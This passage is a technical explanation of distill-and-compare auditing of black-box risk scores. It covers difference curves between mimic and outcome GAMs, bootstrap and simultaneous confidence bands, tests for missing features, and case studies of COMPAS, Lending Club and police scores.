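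These tests measured how well CALMs predict outcomes. An auditor would instead train the reference model and the curves on the black-box scores, and would need new tests to measure fidelity to those scores.

The choice of regions can also be ambiguous. Five refits on different parts of the data all agreed on whether to split a feature for 77% of features, and on the full set of features used to split it for 71%. Reading one plot alone can mislead, because changing one feature can switch which curve applies to another. In the bicycle model, the temperature curve changes between 6 and 7 a.m., so moving a record across that boundary adds between 36 and 334 rentals that do not appear in the hour's curves. Splitting the data does not separate correlated features either. For example, temperature and feeling temperature remain almost identical on working days.

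### Deciding which curves to read alone

An auditor can read a feature's curve on its own if the feature's effect can be distinguished from those of other features and is roughly the same for all kinds of cases. Two measurements are mostly enough to check these conditions.

To check a fitted curve for concurvity, the auditor trains a GAM to predict the curve's values, such as the points each applicant gets for age, from the other features. This detects concurvity that correlations between pairs of features miss. Suppose the other features predict 90% of the variance in the age points, and age accounts for 4% of the variance in the scores. Removing age and refitting would then leave only about 0.4% more of the score variance unexplained. If the copy already misses 4% of that variance, its overall fidelity provides almost no evidence about the age curve.

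For the second, the auditor adds pair terms, purifies them and records the range of the largest one involving each feature. A pair term that varies by 10 points matters a great deal next to a curve that varies by 8. Invented results for the lender might look like this:

| Feature | Share of its curve predictable from other features | Range of its curve (points) | Range of its largest pair term (points) | How to read it |
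|---|---|---|---|---|
| District | 5% | 6 | 1 | Alone |
| Income | 20% | 15 | 10, with debts | Separately for light and heavy debt |
| Debts | 15% | 12 | 10, with income | Separately for low and high income |
| Age | 90% | 8 | 1 | Together with credit history |
| Credit history | 91% | 7 | 1 | Together with age |

Neither measurement has a standard cutoff, so the auditor should compare each with the copy's error and the size of the effect in question. Even the district curve needs enough cases in each district, and its shape should hold when the auditor uses a different learner.

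An auditor who can query the black-box model can check for interactions without relying on the copy. Di Cecco's measure takes two real applicants and exchanges one feature, here their ages:

Q = S(A) − S(A with B's age) − S(B with A's age) + S(B)

Suppose A is 22 and scores 60, but would score 52 at B's age of 45. Being 22 instead of 45 adds a penalty of 8 points to A's score. If B scores 40 but would score 48 at 22, the penalty is also 8 points for B, and Q is 0. If B would score only 41 at 22, the penalty for B is 1 point and Q is 7. Q is zero for every pair of applicants only if age has no interactions in the lender's model.

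Exchanging ages between applicants also helps when age and credit history are correlated, because it changes age while leaving credit history the same. But it also creates impossible applicants, and the lender's model may behave strangely on them. The auditor can reduce this problem by exchanging ages only between applicants with similar credit histories, although few such pairs will differ much in age.

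## Comparing the two models to separate the model's behaviour from the data

Once the auditor knows which curves to read alone and which to read together, they can subtract the outcome model's curves from the mimic model's. A difference may come from the lender's model, from chance, or from a fault in one of the two fits.

### The difference curve

For feature j, the difference curve at the value z is

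dⱼ(z) = b·mⱼ(z) − rⱼ(z)

where mⱼ is the mimic model's shape function, rⱼ is the outcome model's, and b converts score points into log-odds. If the mimic model already predicts log-odds, b is 1. As Tan and colleagues explain, a positive value means that the mimic model assigns more risk than the outcome model does, and a negative value means that it assigns less. For a credit score on which higher means safer, the auditor reverses the score before fitting.

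Both curves average zero over the cases, so their difference does too, and an excess at one value produces a shortfall at others. Suppose the lender adds 0.5 to the log-odds of every applicant under 25, who make up 10% of the cases, and otherwise gets the risk right. The difference curve is then +0.45 below 25 and −0.05 from 25 up, although the lender gives older applicants no discount. If the same penalty applies to one group of a yes/no feature that splits the cases evenly, the difference is +0.25 for that group and −0.25 for the other, and the curve alone cannot show which group the lender scores wrongly. The difference between two points on the curve, such as d(21) − d(45), does not depend on the centering.

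The auditor should also plot the two original curves, because a difference of +0.3 can arise in two ways. The lender may penalize a group whose default rate is ordinary, or it may give no discount to a group that defaults less often. The lender overcharges applicants in both cases, but it has to justify a penalty in the first and the lack of a discount in the second.

### An interval for one value

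A different sample of loans would have given slightly different curves. To estimate how different, Tan and colleagues adapt the bootstrap of little bags, which Sexton and Laake proposed in 2009 for random forests. A little bag is a group of models that share one random sample of the cases:

1. Draw 85% of the cases at random and leave the other 15% for testing.
2. Split the drawn cases into a training set (70% of all cases) and a validation set (15%), and fit both the mimic model and the outcome model. Repeat this split L times. The resulting models form one bag.
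3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until there are K bags.
4. Average each feature's curve within each bag. This removes much of the variation caused by the inner splits and leaves the variation caused by which cases the bag contains.
5. At each value z, compute how much the K averages vary.

Write m̄ₖ(z) for the mimic model's average curve in bag k, in log-odds, and m̄(z) for the average over all bags. The variance is

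Var(m) = (1/K) Σₖ (m̄ₖ(z) − m̄(z))²

The outcome model's variance, Var(r), has the same form. The covariance measures how far the two curves move together from bag to bag:

Cov(m, r) = (1/K) Σₖ (m̄ₖ(z) − m̄(z))(r̄ₖ(z) − r̄(z))

The 95% interval for the difference is then

d̄(z) ± 1.96 √(Var(m) + Var(r) − 2 Cov(m, r))

The covariance arises because both models are fitted to the same cases. If one bag happens to contain many 19-year-olds with debts that the table does not record, both their scores and their default rate will be high, and both curves will rise at 19. Subtracting one curve from the other cancels the shared part of that rise.

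Suppose the difference at age 19 is −0.8, the variances are 0.010 for the mimic model and 0.040 for the outcome model, and the covariance is 0.005. The variance of the difference is 0.010 + 0.040 − 2 × 0.005 = 0.040, so its standard error is 0.2. The 95% interval is −0.8 ± 0.39, or about −1.19 to −0.41. It excludes zero, which suggests that the score understates the risk of 19-year-olds relative to other applicants. Since e^(−0.8) is about 0.45, their relative odds of default under the score are 45% of those implied by the recorded defaults, with an interval from 30% to 66%.

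Without the covariance, the interval would run from −1.24 to −0.36. Most of the uncertainty comes from the outcome model, whose target is noisier. The auditor can also subtract the curves within each bag and take the variance of the K differences, which gives the same answer without computing the variances and covariance separately.

### Why the interval may be too narrow

Tan and colleagues call this estimate conservative, meaning that it overstates the variation and so makes false alarms less likely. The average of L models still contains some variation from the inner splits, and the formula pushes the estimate upward by counting this as sampling variation. The version in *Generalized Random Forests* (2016), which Tan and colleagues rely on for the method's validity, subtracts it.

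That version also draws half of the cases for each bag instead of 85%, and this matters more. Consider the average of n numbers with variance σ². Its true sampling variance is σ²/n. Averages of random subsamples, each containing a fraction f of the cases, vary around the full average with a variance of

(σ²/n) × (1 − f)/f

When each subsample contains half the cases, this variance is exactly σ²/n. When each contains 85% of them, it is only 0.18 times as large, because any two subsamples share most of their cases. The variation left over from the inner splits is too small to make up the difference. Even with a single model per bag, the variance rises only to 0.43 times σ²/n.

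A shape function is more complicated than an average, but its height in each bin is close to an average. If the variances in the example came from 85% samples with many models per bag, the standard error should be about 0.48 instead of 0.2. The interval would then run from −1.73 to 0.13, which includes zero, and the finding about 19-year-olds would no longer be secure. An auditor can avoid the problem by drawing samples of half the data, or correct for it by subtracting the leftover inner variation from the variance and multiplying the result by f/(1 − f), which is 5.7 for 85% samples.

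Experiments show that resampling can badly understate the uncertainty of boosted GAMs. In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 cases from known additive functions and computed ordinary bootstrap intervals from 250 resamples. Intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 29% of the time with five features and 51% with 20. These percentages do not carry over directly to little-bag intervals for single curves, because they were measured on intervals for whole predictions.

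Fang and colleagues propose a different kind of boosting that adds each new tree to a running average instead of a sum. The fitted curves then converge to a form of regression whose errors are approximately normal in large samples, so the program can compute intervals without refitting. In the same simulation, these intervals covered the truth 94.5% to 95.1% of the time. With five features, they took 3 seconds to compute instead of the bootstrap's 26, but were almost seven times as wide. The predictions were also less accurate, with an RMSE of 0.66 against 0.51.

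The theory assumes a numerical target with constant noise. This suits a mimic model better than an outcome model, and Fang and colleagues leave yes/no outcomes to later work. The theory also covers only one model at a time, but the uncertainty in the difference curve depends on the covariance between the two models. *The Infinitesimal Jackknife and Combinations of Models* (Ghosal, Zhou and Hooker, 2022) shows how to estimate the covariance between any two models fitted to the same data. The infinitesimal jackknife uses how much a prediction changes when one case is given slightly more weight. If giving the same cases more weight moves both models' predictions in the same direction, the covariance is positive.

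### Intervals for whole curves

All the intervals so far are pointwise, so each applies to one value chosen in advance. An auditor usually scans the whole curve for places where the interval excludes zero, which makes a false positive more likely. If the curve for age behaved like ten independent estimates and the true difference were zero everywhere, at least one of the ten 95% intervals would still exclude zero about 40% of the time.

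A whole-curve band, also known as a simultaneous band, contains the entire true curve in 95% of samples. *Continuous-time modelling of behavioural responses in animal movement* (2022) recommends such bands for difference curves. It compares the behaviour of beaked whales before and after exposure to sonar, which leads to the same question as an audit: could the true difference be zero everywhere? The recipe there uses random draws of a spline's coefficients, and it carries over to little bags:

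1. For each bag, subtract the average difference curve from the bag's own difference curve, and divide the result at each value by the standard deviation across bags.
2. Record the largest absolute result anywhere on the curve.
3. Find the number q that 95% of these maxima do not exceed.
4. Draw the band at d̄(z) ± q times the corrected standard error.

For ten independent estimates, q would be about 2.8 instead of 1.96. With a standard error of 0.2, the band at age 19 would run from −1.36 to −0.24 and still exclude zero. The auditor needs several hundred bags for this, because with 20 bags the 95th percentile depends on one or two of them. In 2,000 simulations of the whale method, the band contained the whole true curve 95.6% of the time.

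*Autoregressive Wild Bootstrap Inference for Nonparametric Trends* (2018) builds a band by widening the pointwise intervals until about 95% of the resampled curves lie entirely inside them. The method needs no standard errors, but the resampled curves must have the right spread.

A band of the right width can still be in the wrong place, because smoothing flattens peaks in every resample. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Simultaneous inference for additive regression*, correct for this in GAMs that estimate each point of a curve from the cases within a window around it. The error from smoothing grows roughly with the square of the window's width, so they fit the model with several widths and extrapolate to a width of zero. Suppose the estimate at age 22 is 0.50 with a two-year window and 0.38 with a four-year one. The squared widths are 4 and 16, so the estimate falls by 0.01 per unit of squared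 width, and extrapolating to zero gives a corrected value of 0.54.

In simulations, the corrected bands covered the true curve about as often as bands from a procedure that was given all the other curves in advance. The theory requires continuous features and a positive density for every combination of values, and it does not cover boosted trees. An auditor using trees can still refit both models with weaker smoothing and check whether the difference grows or shrinks.

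### Testing many features

A whole-curve band covers only one feature. If the table has 40 features and the score follows the outcomes exactly, 95% bands will produce two false findings on average. If the features were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be 87%. Searching all the features, rather than testing one suspected in advance, therefore requires stricter tests.

The simplest correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of features, so each of the 40 bands has an error rate of 0.125% instead of 5%. For a single value per feature, this raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 3.23. A less conservative method takes the maximum in step 2 over all the features' curves, which accounts for curves that vary together. An auditor who only wants leads for further checks can instead control the expected share of false findings among those reported, for example with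 the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

If the auditor was suspicious of how the lender treats young applicants before seeing any curves, they can write that down and test age alone at the 5% level. They then test the remaining features separately, using the stricter threshold.

In a large sample, a difference between the two models can be statistically clear but too small to matter. With 100,000 loans, this may be true of a difference of 0.02 in log-odds, which changes a default probability of 10% by less than 0.2 percentage points. It helps to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter to an applicant.

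### Do the curves describe the model or the data?

Because the scores and the outcomes are closely related, a mimic model might in principle show little more than the patterns in the data. Subtracting one model from the other would then reveal nothing about the black-box model.

Tan and colleagues tested this in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* using F1, the formula without interactions. A small neural network trained on F1 and the copy of that network were equally inaccurate. They also trained a large network on the same cases and copied it. The table gives each model's error against the labels, which are the values F1 produces.

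| Model | RMSE |
|---|---|
| GAM fitted to the labels | 0.02 |
| Large network | 0.14 |
| Copy of the large network | 0.12 |
| Small network | 0.46 |
| Copy of the small network | 0.46 |

The GAM trained on the labels recovered the true curves almost perfectly, so neither the data nor the learner can explain the copies' errors. The large network's curves missed some complex parts of the true shapes, and the small network's curves differed visibly from both the true curves and the large network's. The experiment is in effect a small distill-and-compare audit, with the label-trained GAM as the outcome model, and the difference curves show where each network made errors.

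An earlier version of the work, by Tan and colleagues, included a harder test that used the curves to predict where the networks would fail. At points where the large network's copied curves departed from the truth, the network's RMSE was 0.17, compared with 0.14 overall. At points where the small network's copied curves matched the truth, its RMSE was 0.42, compared with 0.48 overall. Both differences are modest, but they are in the predicted direction and were measured on the networks' own outputs, not the copies'.

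The results for the large network also call for caution. Its copy had a squared error about a quarter smaller than the network's, so it had smoothed away some of the network's mistakes. F1 was an easy case too, with independent features and no interactions.

The pneumonia experiment, in the same earlier version, used data from real patients and a pattern that existed only in the black-box model. Doctors often replace a measurement with a category, such as normal or high. Tan and colleagues trained a neural network on measurements that experts had divided into such ranges. They fitted GAMs to the network's outputs, using the original continuous measurements as features. The GAMs' curves for blood oxygen and breathing rate still changed at the experts' cut points. For comparison, they also fitted GAMs to the outputs of a second network trained on the continuous values.

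This is much like searching for a rule that a lender wrote by hand, such as a penalty that starts at 25. But the evidence is limited to plots of two features, and the study does not report how precisely the copies located the cut points.

### Two audits with known answers

Tan and colleagues also tried the method on two scores for which they knew some of the right answers. The first was the weapon-possession score for police stops in New York, which is

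S = 3 × (suspicious object) + 1 × (sight or sound of criminal activity) + 1 × (bulge in clothing)

Each term in brackets is 1 if the officer recorded that circumstance and 0 otherwise. A suspicious object counts only if it was recorded as the primary reason for the stop, and criminal activity only if it was recorded as a secondary reason. Tan and colleagues computed the score for 126,457 stops in 2012 and fitted a mimic model with 40 features. It recovered the coefficients 3, 1 and 1, and gave the other 37 features a coefficient of 0.

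The test was easy, because even a linear model can copy this score exactly. But it does show that the mimic model did not spread the effects over 37 irrelevant features, some of which presumably correlate with the three that matter.

The Chicago Police score was a more realistic test. The department released arrest data from 2012 to 2016 with 16 features and said that the score used only eight of them, which did not include race or sex. Tan and colleagues gave the mimic model all 16. Its curves showed effects for the eight features the department had listed and were flat for the rest, which agreed with the department's statement. The outcome model's curves for the eight unused features were not flat, so those features carried information about shootings that the score did not use.

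The difference curves for race and sex were therefore not zero, although the mimic model showed no effect of either. An auditor who looked only at the differences might have concluded that the score depended on race in some unusual way, when the outcomes, not the score, varied with race.

The result is encouraging because the mimic model distinguished the features the score used from those it didn't, despite imperfect fidelity. But it depends on a visual comparison of plots and on the department's own account of its model. If the table had lacked a feature that the score used, race could have acted as a proxy for that feature and shown an effect in the plots.

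A flat curve for race does not rule out racial bias, although Tan and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the black-box model neither used race nor shows racial bias. A flat curve means that two people who match on the other features get about the same score whatever their race. If the police arrest members of one group more often for the same conduct, that group will have longer arrest records and higher average scores, and the curve for race can still be flat.

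### Explaining a difference

A difference that passes the statistical tests still needs an explanation. Tan and colleagues suggest asking what inside the black-box model could produce it. If the two models have nearly the same curve for income, for example, the mimic model is probably copying the score well, which makes a difference for age more credible.

The table lists seven explanations, with examples from the lender and a check for each.

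| Explanation | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse cases | A dozen borrowers are over 80, so one default moves the outcome model's curve. | Count the cases at each value, and see whether the whole-curve band includes zero. |
| Model form | Young people default more only if they have heavy debts. The lender's model has no interactions, so it penalizes all of them. | Add the same pair terms to both models. The outcome model should have a strong age–debt term that the mimic model lacks. |
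| Deliberate simplification | The lender treats everyone over 70 alike because it has few records of them. | Look for a mimic curve that is flat beyond a round number and has a narrow interval where the outcome model's is wide. |
| Data shift | The lender built the score on older loans, when young borrowers defaulted more. | Fit the outcome model to early and late loans separately. The difference should be smaller for the early ones. |
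| Miscalibration | A score point means more risk at the top of the scale than at the bottom. | Plot default rates against scores, calibrate, and refit the mimic model. |
| Missing features | The lender knows applicants' job histories, which correlate with age. | Test whether both models err on the same cases, and add the feature if possible. |
| Unequal noise or smoothing | The outcome model smooths away a real drop in risk at 25 that the mimic model shows. | Match the settings of the two models, then run the simulation below. |

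More than one explanation can apply. The lender may have simplified its treatment of older applicants because it had few of them, and the auditor's data may also include few applicants of those ages. When two features correlate, such as age and credit history, the models may also divide their shared effect differently, which produces difference curves of opposite sign. Adding the two differences for typical applicants shows whether they cancel.

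The fitting procedure needs its own check because small choices can have large effects. In the replicated Amazon audit in *Rule of Thumb*, a mimic model using logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which sets weak coefficients to zero, gave importance to only one feature, whether Amazon owned the brand. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which shrinks coefficients without removing them, distributed the importance differently.

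An auditor can measure how much difference the procedure creates by simulating outcomes for which the score is exactly right:

1. Convert each borrower's calibrated score into a probability of default.
2. Draw an artificial default or repayment for each borrower with that probability.
3. Fit the outcome model to the artificial outcomes with the usual settings, and subtract its curves from the mimic model's.
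4. Repeat this a few hundred times.

Any difference in these runs must come from noise, smoothing, or the change from squared error to log loss. If the real difference at age 19 is −0.8 and the simulated ones nearly all lie between −0.3 and 0.3, the procedure probably didn't cause it. If the simulated differences often reach −0.8, the procedure alone could explain the real one, and the auditor can't report it as a finding. The auditor can also use the simulation to set the threshold for a search over many features, by recording the largest standardized difference in each run. The simulation cannot test for data shift, because the artificial outcomes come from the score itself.

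### When the recorded outcomes are biased

A difference curve near zero does not clear a score, because a bias in the recorded outcomes can enter both models.

If biased records add a distortion e(z) to the curve t(z) that correct records would give, the outcome model learns t + e. If the lender fitted its score to records with the same bias, the mimic model also learns t + e, so the difference is zero and the audit misses the bias. If the lender's score follows the true risk instead, the mimic model learns t, so the difference is −e and the audit wrongly flags the score.

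Suppose 10% of borrowers in the district where staff record a default after 30 days would count as defaulters under the 90-day rule, but the records show 16%. The earlier cutoff raises the district's recorded log-odds of default by −1.66 − (−2.20) = 0.54. Judged against these records, a lender appears to be right if it penalizes the district by that amount, and appears to understate the district's risk if it doesn't.

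Collecting more records of the same kind cannot reveal the problem. If 20% of people in each of two neighborhoods commit some offence within a year, and the police detect 60% of the offenders in one and 30% in the other, the recorded rates are 12% and 6%. True rates of 12% and 6% with perfect detection would produce the same records, so no analysis of those records can distinguish the two situations. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that historical discrimination against African Americans may have biased the outcomes in their own criminal-justice data.

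To detect such a bias, the auditor needs information beyond the recorded outcomes, and the best source is often the raw data behind them. With the dates of every payment, the auditor can apply the 90-day rule to all districts and refit the outcome model. If the lender won't release the dates for every loan, a random sample can be enough. Suppose the auditor rechecks 100 of the district's recorded defaults and finds that 62 meet the 90-day rule. Every loan that is 90 days late has also been 30 days late, so no true defaults are missing from the records, and the estimated true rate is 16% × 0.62, or about 10%. Allowing for sampling error, the range is 8.4% to 11.4%, clearly below the recorded 16%.

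A change in recording practice can serve the same purpose. If the district switches to the 90-day rule and its recorded default rate falls immediately while rates elsewhere stay the same, the old rule probably caused the excess. For crime, surveys that ask people about offences they have committed or suffered do not depend on whom the police choose to stop.

Missing outcomes, such as those of rejected applicants or people officers never searched, need a different remedy. A lender could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject and record whether they repay. This costs money, but it is the most direct way to learn whether their scores were accurate.

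All of these sources have their own errors. People underreport offences in surveys, and staff who recheck old loans may know what their colleagues decided. A second measure helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those in the original records.

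## Audits of real scores: COMPAS and Lending Club

Tan and colleagues first tested distill-and-compare on two scores with partly known answers, then applied it to two scores whose inputs and model type they did not know. COMPAS estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and Lending Club's grades estimate the risk that a borrower will default. The COMPAS audit is harder to interpret because the data lack much of the information the score uses.

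### The COMPAS data

COMPAS is a product of Northpointe, now called equivant. Most defendants in Broward County, Florida, answer a COMPAS questionnaire when they enter jail, and the software converts their answers into scores from 1 to 10. The news organization ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people assessed there in 2013 and 2014.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them to public court records by name and date of birth. They counted a person as reoffending if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and failures to appear in court. Their main sample had 6,172 people, of whom 2,809 (46%) reoffended. When they checked 400 random cases, 3.75% had someone else's records attached, with a margin of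 error of 1.8 percentage points.

The COMPAS data contain criminal records and basic facts about each person, but not the answers to the questionnaire. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) used Northpointe's documentation to count the items behind each subscale, the company's term for a component of the score. Even after they added probation records from the county clerk, the data still lacked many of these items.

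| Subscale | Items available | Score that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | 4 of 4 | General recidivism |
| Substance abuse | 0 of 10 | General recidivism |
| Vocational/educational | 0 of 12 | General and violent recidivism |
| History of violence | 8 of 9 | Violent recidivism |
| History of noncompliance | 3 of 5 | Violent recidivism |

The general score, the one in the audit, also uses a person's current age and age at first arrest. Twenty-two of the 26 items in its subscales are missing. The questionnaire includes a question about how hard it is for the person to find a job that pays above the minimum wage.

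The size of the gap depends on how inputs are counted. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* gives six inputs to the risk assessment, not the 137 that critics often cite. That figure probably counts each subscale as one input, so the same answers would still be missing.

### Where the two models disagree

Tan and colleagues fitted both models to fewer than 7,000 people from these data. The curves for the number of prior offences nearly coincide, and their 95% intervals overlap over most of the range. COMPAS seems to add about as much risk for a long record as the outcomes support.

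The age curves are also similar from 20 to 70. But at 18 and 19, the mimic model assigns low risk, while the outcome model's curve appears to be at its highest. The curves separate again above 70, where the outcome model's interval is much wider than the mimic model's. This second difference is weak evidence, because only about 30 people (0.5% of the sample) are over 70, and intervals based on 85% samples can be less than half as wide as they should be.

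Tan and colleagues suggest that COMPAS may be too simple for the youngest defendants. When they added pair terms to a GAM, very young age interacted strongly with sex, charge severity and length of stay. A score without interactions could lower the risk of some 18-year-olds only by lowering it for all of them. However, the outcome model apparently had no pair terms either, and its curve is highest at 18, so a lack of interactions does not by itself explain why COMPAS would rate this group as low risk.

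The curves for sex point in opposite directions, with the mimic model assigning women more risk than the outcomes support and men less. ProPublica found the same pattern without using a GAM. Women were 19.4% more likely than comparable men to get a medium or high score. Among people rated high risk, 47.5% of the women and 61.2% of the men reoffended within two years, so the same rating meant less risk for a woman. Northpointe offers a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

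Missing answers could explain why women get higher general scores. In ProPublica's regression for the violent recidivism score, women scored lower than comparable men. The violent score does not use the substance abuse subscale, so answers about drugs may raise women's general scores. But the violent score also counts past violence, which could lower women's scores even if the answers about drugs make no difference.

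The mimic model assigns more risk to Black defendants and less to white defendants than the outcome model does. But among people with medium or high scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so by this measure the scores did not overstate the risk of Black defendants relative to white defendants.

Both findings can be true. The rates compare people with similar scores, while the race curves compare people with the same age, criminal record and other recorded features. If the score overstates Black defendants' risk when those features are the same, but not among people with similar scores, it must understate the risk associated with some other features common among Black defendants.

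### Too few people or too few inputs

No student model reproduced the COMPAS scores well. The RMSE was 2.11 for a linear model, 2.01 for a GAM, 2.00 for a GAM with pairwise interactions and 2.02 for a random forest. If the scores were spread evenly over the integers 1 to 10, their variance would be 8.25, and an RMSE of 2.0 would leave 48% of it unexplained.

The learner is unlikely to be the problem, because the random forest did no better than the GAM and hardly better than a linear model. Sample size also seems unlikely to be the problem, because the RMSE barely changed when Tan and colleagues added some 3,000 people or cut the training data to 1,000.

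The reported errors allow a rough estimate of what unlimited data would achieve. Squared error usually falls toward a floor, and the distance from the floor shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training cases. Assume that the original training set had about 4,300 people, or 70% of the sample:

| Training cases | Reported RMSE | RMSE from the 1/n rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 (used to fit the rule) |
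| 4,300 | 2.0 | 2.0 (used to fit the rule) |
| 7,300 | 1.98 | 1.99 |
| Unlimited | – | 1.97 |

The floor is approximate because the reported figures are rounded, but it is clearly far from zero. Data on more people of the same kind, with the same features, would barely improve the copy.

Random variation in the scores probably doesn't explain this floor, because COMPAS is a computer program and Rudin and colleagues expect no noise in its output apart from typing errors. Rounding to whole numbers adds an error of only about 0.3 points. Missing inputs are the most likely reason for the rest of the error, and the table of subscales shows that many are missing.

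### A test for missing features

In most audits, auditors don't know which inputs are missing, so Tan and colleagues devised a test that needs only the two fitted models. Suppose COMPAS raises the scores of people who report drug problems, and these people do reoffend more often. If the audit data omit drug problems, the mimic model will underestimate these people's scores and the outcome model will underestimate their risk, so the two models' errors should be positively correlated.

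Tan and colleagues used three measures of correlation. Pearson's measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, Spearman's does the same for their ranks, and Kendall's compares the number of pairs of cases ranked in the same order on both quantities with the number ranked in opposite orders. The table gives 95% intervals.

| Score | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.10 to 0.13 | 0.10 to 0.14 | 0.08 to 0.10 |
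| Lending Club | 0.00 to 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.01 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Stop-and-Frisk | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.03 to 0.01 | −0.02 to 0.01 |
| Chicago Police | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.02 |

Only COMPAS shows a clear correlation. Its intervals look too narrow, since sampling error for a correlation among 6,200 people is about ±0.025. For Pearson's measure, a range of 0.09 to 0.14 is more realistic and still excludes zero.

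A correlation of 0.1 is small, but with a yes/no outcome it stays small even when the missing feature is important. Suppose half of all defendants report a drug problem, and this answer accounts for the mimic model's entire error of 2 points up or down. If 55% of those who report a problem reoffend and 35% of the others do, the correlation between the two models' errors is only 0.2.

That calculation keeps the signs of the errors. Tan and colleagues write the errors as distances, which have no sign, and this creates two problems. In the example, the size of the mimic model's error is 2 points for everyone, so it cannot correlate with anything, and the test would miss the drug question.

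The sizes of the errors can also correlate when no feature is missing. Scores cannot fall below 1, which tends to keep the mimic model's errors small for low-risk people, and the outcome model's errors are small for the same people. At a predicted probability of 10%, the outcome model's average absolute error is 0.18, compared with 0.5 at 50%. An auditor can avoid both difficulties by correlating the signed errors, S(x) − m(x) and y − p(x), where y is the outcome and p(x) the predicted probability. A missing feature that raises the score but is associated with less reoffending then produces a negative correlation.

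Even signed errors can correlate for other reasons:

- **Wrong records.** If a person's file belongs to someone else, both the prior offences and the new arrests are wrong, and both models may err.
- **A shared gap in the models.** If the score and the outcomes contain the same interaction and neither GAM does, both will err on the same cases. A random forest would then copy the score better than the GAM, which did not happen with COMPAS.
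- **Effects of the score.** Broward County uses COMPAS to decide whom to release before trial. If a high score leads to closer supervision, officers may detect more offences among people whose scores are higher than their recorded features suggest.

The test also cannot detect that a feature is missing from the table if the score uses it but it is unrelated to the outcome. Leaving it out increases the mimic model's error but not the outcome model's, so the correlation stays at zero. Suppose the lender from earlier adds 10 points for everyone who applied through a particular broker, and those applicants default no more than others. The test would not reveal that the broker is missing, which is a serious limitation because an auditor wants to find this kind of penalty. Nor can the test reveal a missing feature that the remaining ones predict well, because both models can reconstruct its effect.

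The near-zero results for Stop-and-Frisk and Chicago appear correct, because the tables contained every input the scores were known to use. They show that the test does not always report a missing feature, but not how often it detects one that is missing. For Lending Club, whose inputs nobody outside the company knew, the result makes a missing feature less likely only if that feature also predicts default.

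### Does COMPAS depend on race?

ProPublica had already reported a racial difference in the scores. Its regression modeled the chance of a medium or high score from race, sex, three age groups, the number of priors, the type of charge and whether the person later reoffended. ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get such a score. The 45% is for a man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no priors and no later offence, whose chance is 18% if he is white and 26% if he is Black.

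Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel concluded in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016) that ProPublica had relied on faulty statistics and had not shown COMPAS to be biased. Northpointe also called ProPublica's regression misspecified. ProPublica explained in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that it was testing whether race was related to high scores after controlling for age, sex and criminal history, not trying to predict who would reoffend.

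Tan and colleagues studied a similar question using more flexible curves, and kept race in both models so that its effect would not spread over correlated features. They argue that excluding race from a score mainly lets its owners claim, incorrectly, that the score is unbiased. They would therefore count a racial difference in the mimic model as a sign of bias even if COMPAS never used race.

Rudin and colleagues reject both this analysis and ProPublica's. They think a GAM is probably the right form for COMPAS, but they argue that a model with so few of the inputs cannot show how COMPAS uses any of them. Each curve also includes the effects of missing inputs that correlate with its feature. Suppose COMPAS adds 2 points when a person says that well-paid work is hard to find, and 50% of Black defendants say so, but only 30% of white defendants of the same age with the same record. The mimic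 model's race curve will show a gap of 0.4 points, even though COMPAS does not use race.

This objection is decisive against reading the mimic model's race curve as evidence that COMPAS uses race. It has less force against the difference curve, because the absent answers affect the outcome model too. Let each unit of an absent input raise the rescaled score by w and the log-odds of reoffending by v. Let Black defendants average Δ more units of it than white defendants with the same recorded features. The gaps between the two groups are then approximately

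mimic model: wΔ
outcome model: vΔ
difference: (w − v)Δ

If the job question predicts reoffending as strongly as its weight in COMPAS implies, w equals v and the difference is zero. If chance, calibration and the other explanations are ruled out, a positive difference means COMPAS gives the absent input more weight than the outcomes support. That would matter to a defendant, but it would not show that COMPAS uses race.

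Rudin and colleagues tried to recover part of COMPAS in a way that absent inputs would not distort:

1. According to their reading of the documentation, the raw score behind the 1-to-10 score is a sum of terms. Only current age and age at first arrest can lower it.
2. At any given age, the lowest possible score therefore belongs to someone whose first arrest is the current one and whose other answers add nothing.
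3. If the data include such a person at almost every age, the lowest raw score at each age traces the age term.
4. Subtracting the age term leaves a remainder, which they tried to predict from criminal history, with and without race.

The lowest scores fell by 0.056 raw points per year of age up to 33, by 0.033 from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 after that, whereas the documentation implies a straight line. ProPublica's three age groups could not capture this curve. Because race and age are correlated in these data, ProPublica's estimate for race may include some of the effect of age. A GAM avoids this problem because it can fit a curve of any shape for age.

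The reconstruction conflicts with the mimic model in one respect, because its age term is highest for the youngest defendants while the mimic model's age curve is low at 18 and 19. If the reconstruction is right, the low values come from something other than how COMPAS treats age, perhaps questionnaire answers that add few points for teenagers. The mimic model's age curve would then include the effect of inputs the model lacks, a problem Rudin and colleagues warn about.

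The reconstruction also has weaknesses. The researchers could not check step 3 for the substance abuse and vocational subscales because they lacked the answers to those questions. They fitted the general score's age term to only 100 people. Their method is also sensitive to errors in individual records because it relies on the lowest scores, and they removed fewer than ten people per score as apparent errors.

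Their evidence on race comes from the remainder. The table gives the RMSE for the general score, in raw points.

| Learner | Without race | With race | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 | 3.8% |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 3.3% |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 | 5.7% |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 3.8% |

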